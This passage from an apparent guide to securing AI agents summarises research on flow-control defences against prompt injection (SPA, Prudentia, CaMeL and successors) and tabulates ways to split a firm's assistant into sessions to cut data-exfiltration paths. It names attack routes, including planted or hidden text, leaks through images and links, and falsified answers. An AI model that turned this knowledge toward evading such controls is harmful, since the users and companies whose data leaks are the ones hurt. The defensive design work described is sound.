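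*SPA* (2026) describes a design for agents that keep working across several requests. In its tests on single requests, four of 949 attacks succeeded without flow control and none succeeded with it, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%. Few companies would turn on flow control based on those figures alone. The case for doing so is that the four successes came from the benchmark's own attacks. A determined attacker would revise the text, but the label rules don't depend on its wording.

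Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that agents should be compared by how much they can do without human approval, rather than by task completion. Many ordinary agents ask a person before every important action, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action would break a rule. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks with no approvals.

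Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but more depends on that one decision, so the request would have to show everything the model will read, including any hidden text.

Among CaMeL's other successors, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends it to groups of cooperating agents, and *CaMeLoT* extends it to rules about the order of actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists what a company would still have to add, including checks for manipulated answers and checks on the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts completely. Supabase recommends CaMeL to developers who run the whole system, including the model. A company that buys a finished assistant usually can't add labels to it, so it has to rely on permissions,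 separate sessions and blocking the routes by which data could leave.

### The six-source assistant again

Splitting the software firm's assistant into four sessions would leave two paths, but it would separate the mailbox from the drive, so the account manager couldn't ask about Harlow Freight's renewal. Splitting it by task is better. One session reads all five company sources but can't send anything, and another browses the web with no company data. A third answers tickets, using only the records of the customer who wrote each one.

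| Design | Paths | What one attack could take | What staff give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six sources in one session | 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 | Anything the login can open | Nothing |
| The same, with narrower permissions and secrets removed | 75 | Fewer records, and few passwords or keys | Some searches |
| Drive, sales system and logs together; the others separate | 2 | The mailbox or the tickets | Questions that need both mail and documents |
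| A reading session and a web session | (4 × 5 × 0) + (1 × 0 × 1) = 0 | Nothing, if no other way out exists | Automatic replies, and web research that uses company data |
| The same, plus a session that answers tickets | 1 | That customer's own records | Looking up how staff fixed the fault for others |

The fourth design suits the account manager, who gets an answer from the email, the memo and the customer record, then writes to Harlow Freight personally. If the reading session could answer tickets by itself, it would have one way out and 4 × 5 × 1 = 20 paths. The separate ticket session adds only one path, to data the customer mostly has already.

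The figure stays at zero only if the chat window loads no outside images and shows links as plain text. Text also can't pass between the sessions, so they can't share memories, and it is risky for staff to paste answers into the web session. Planted text could still falsify the answer, so the account manager should open the original email before acting on the answer.
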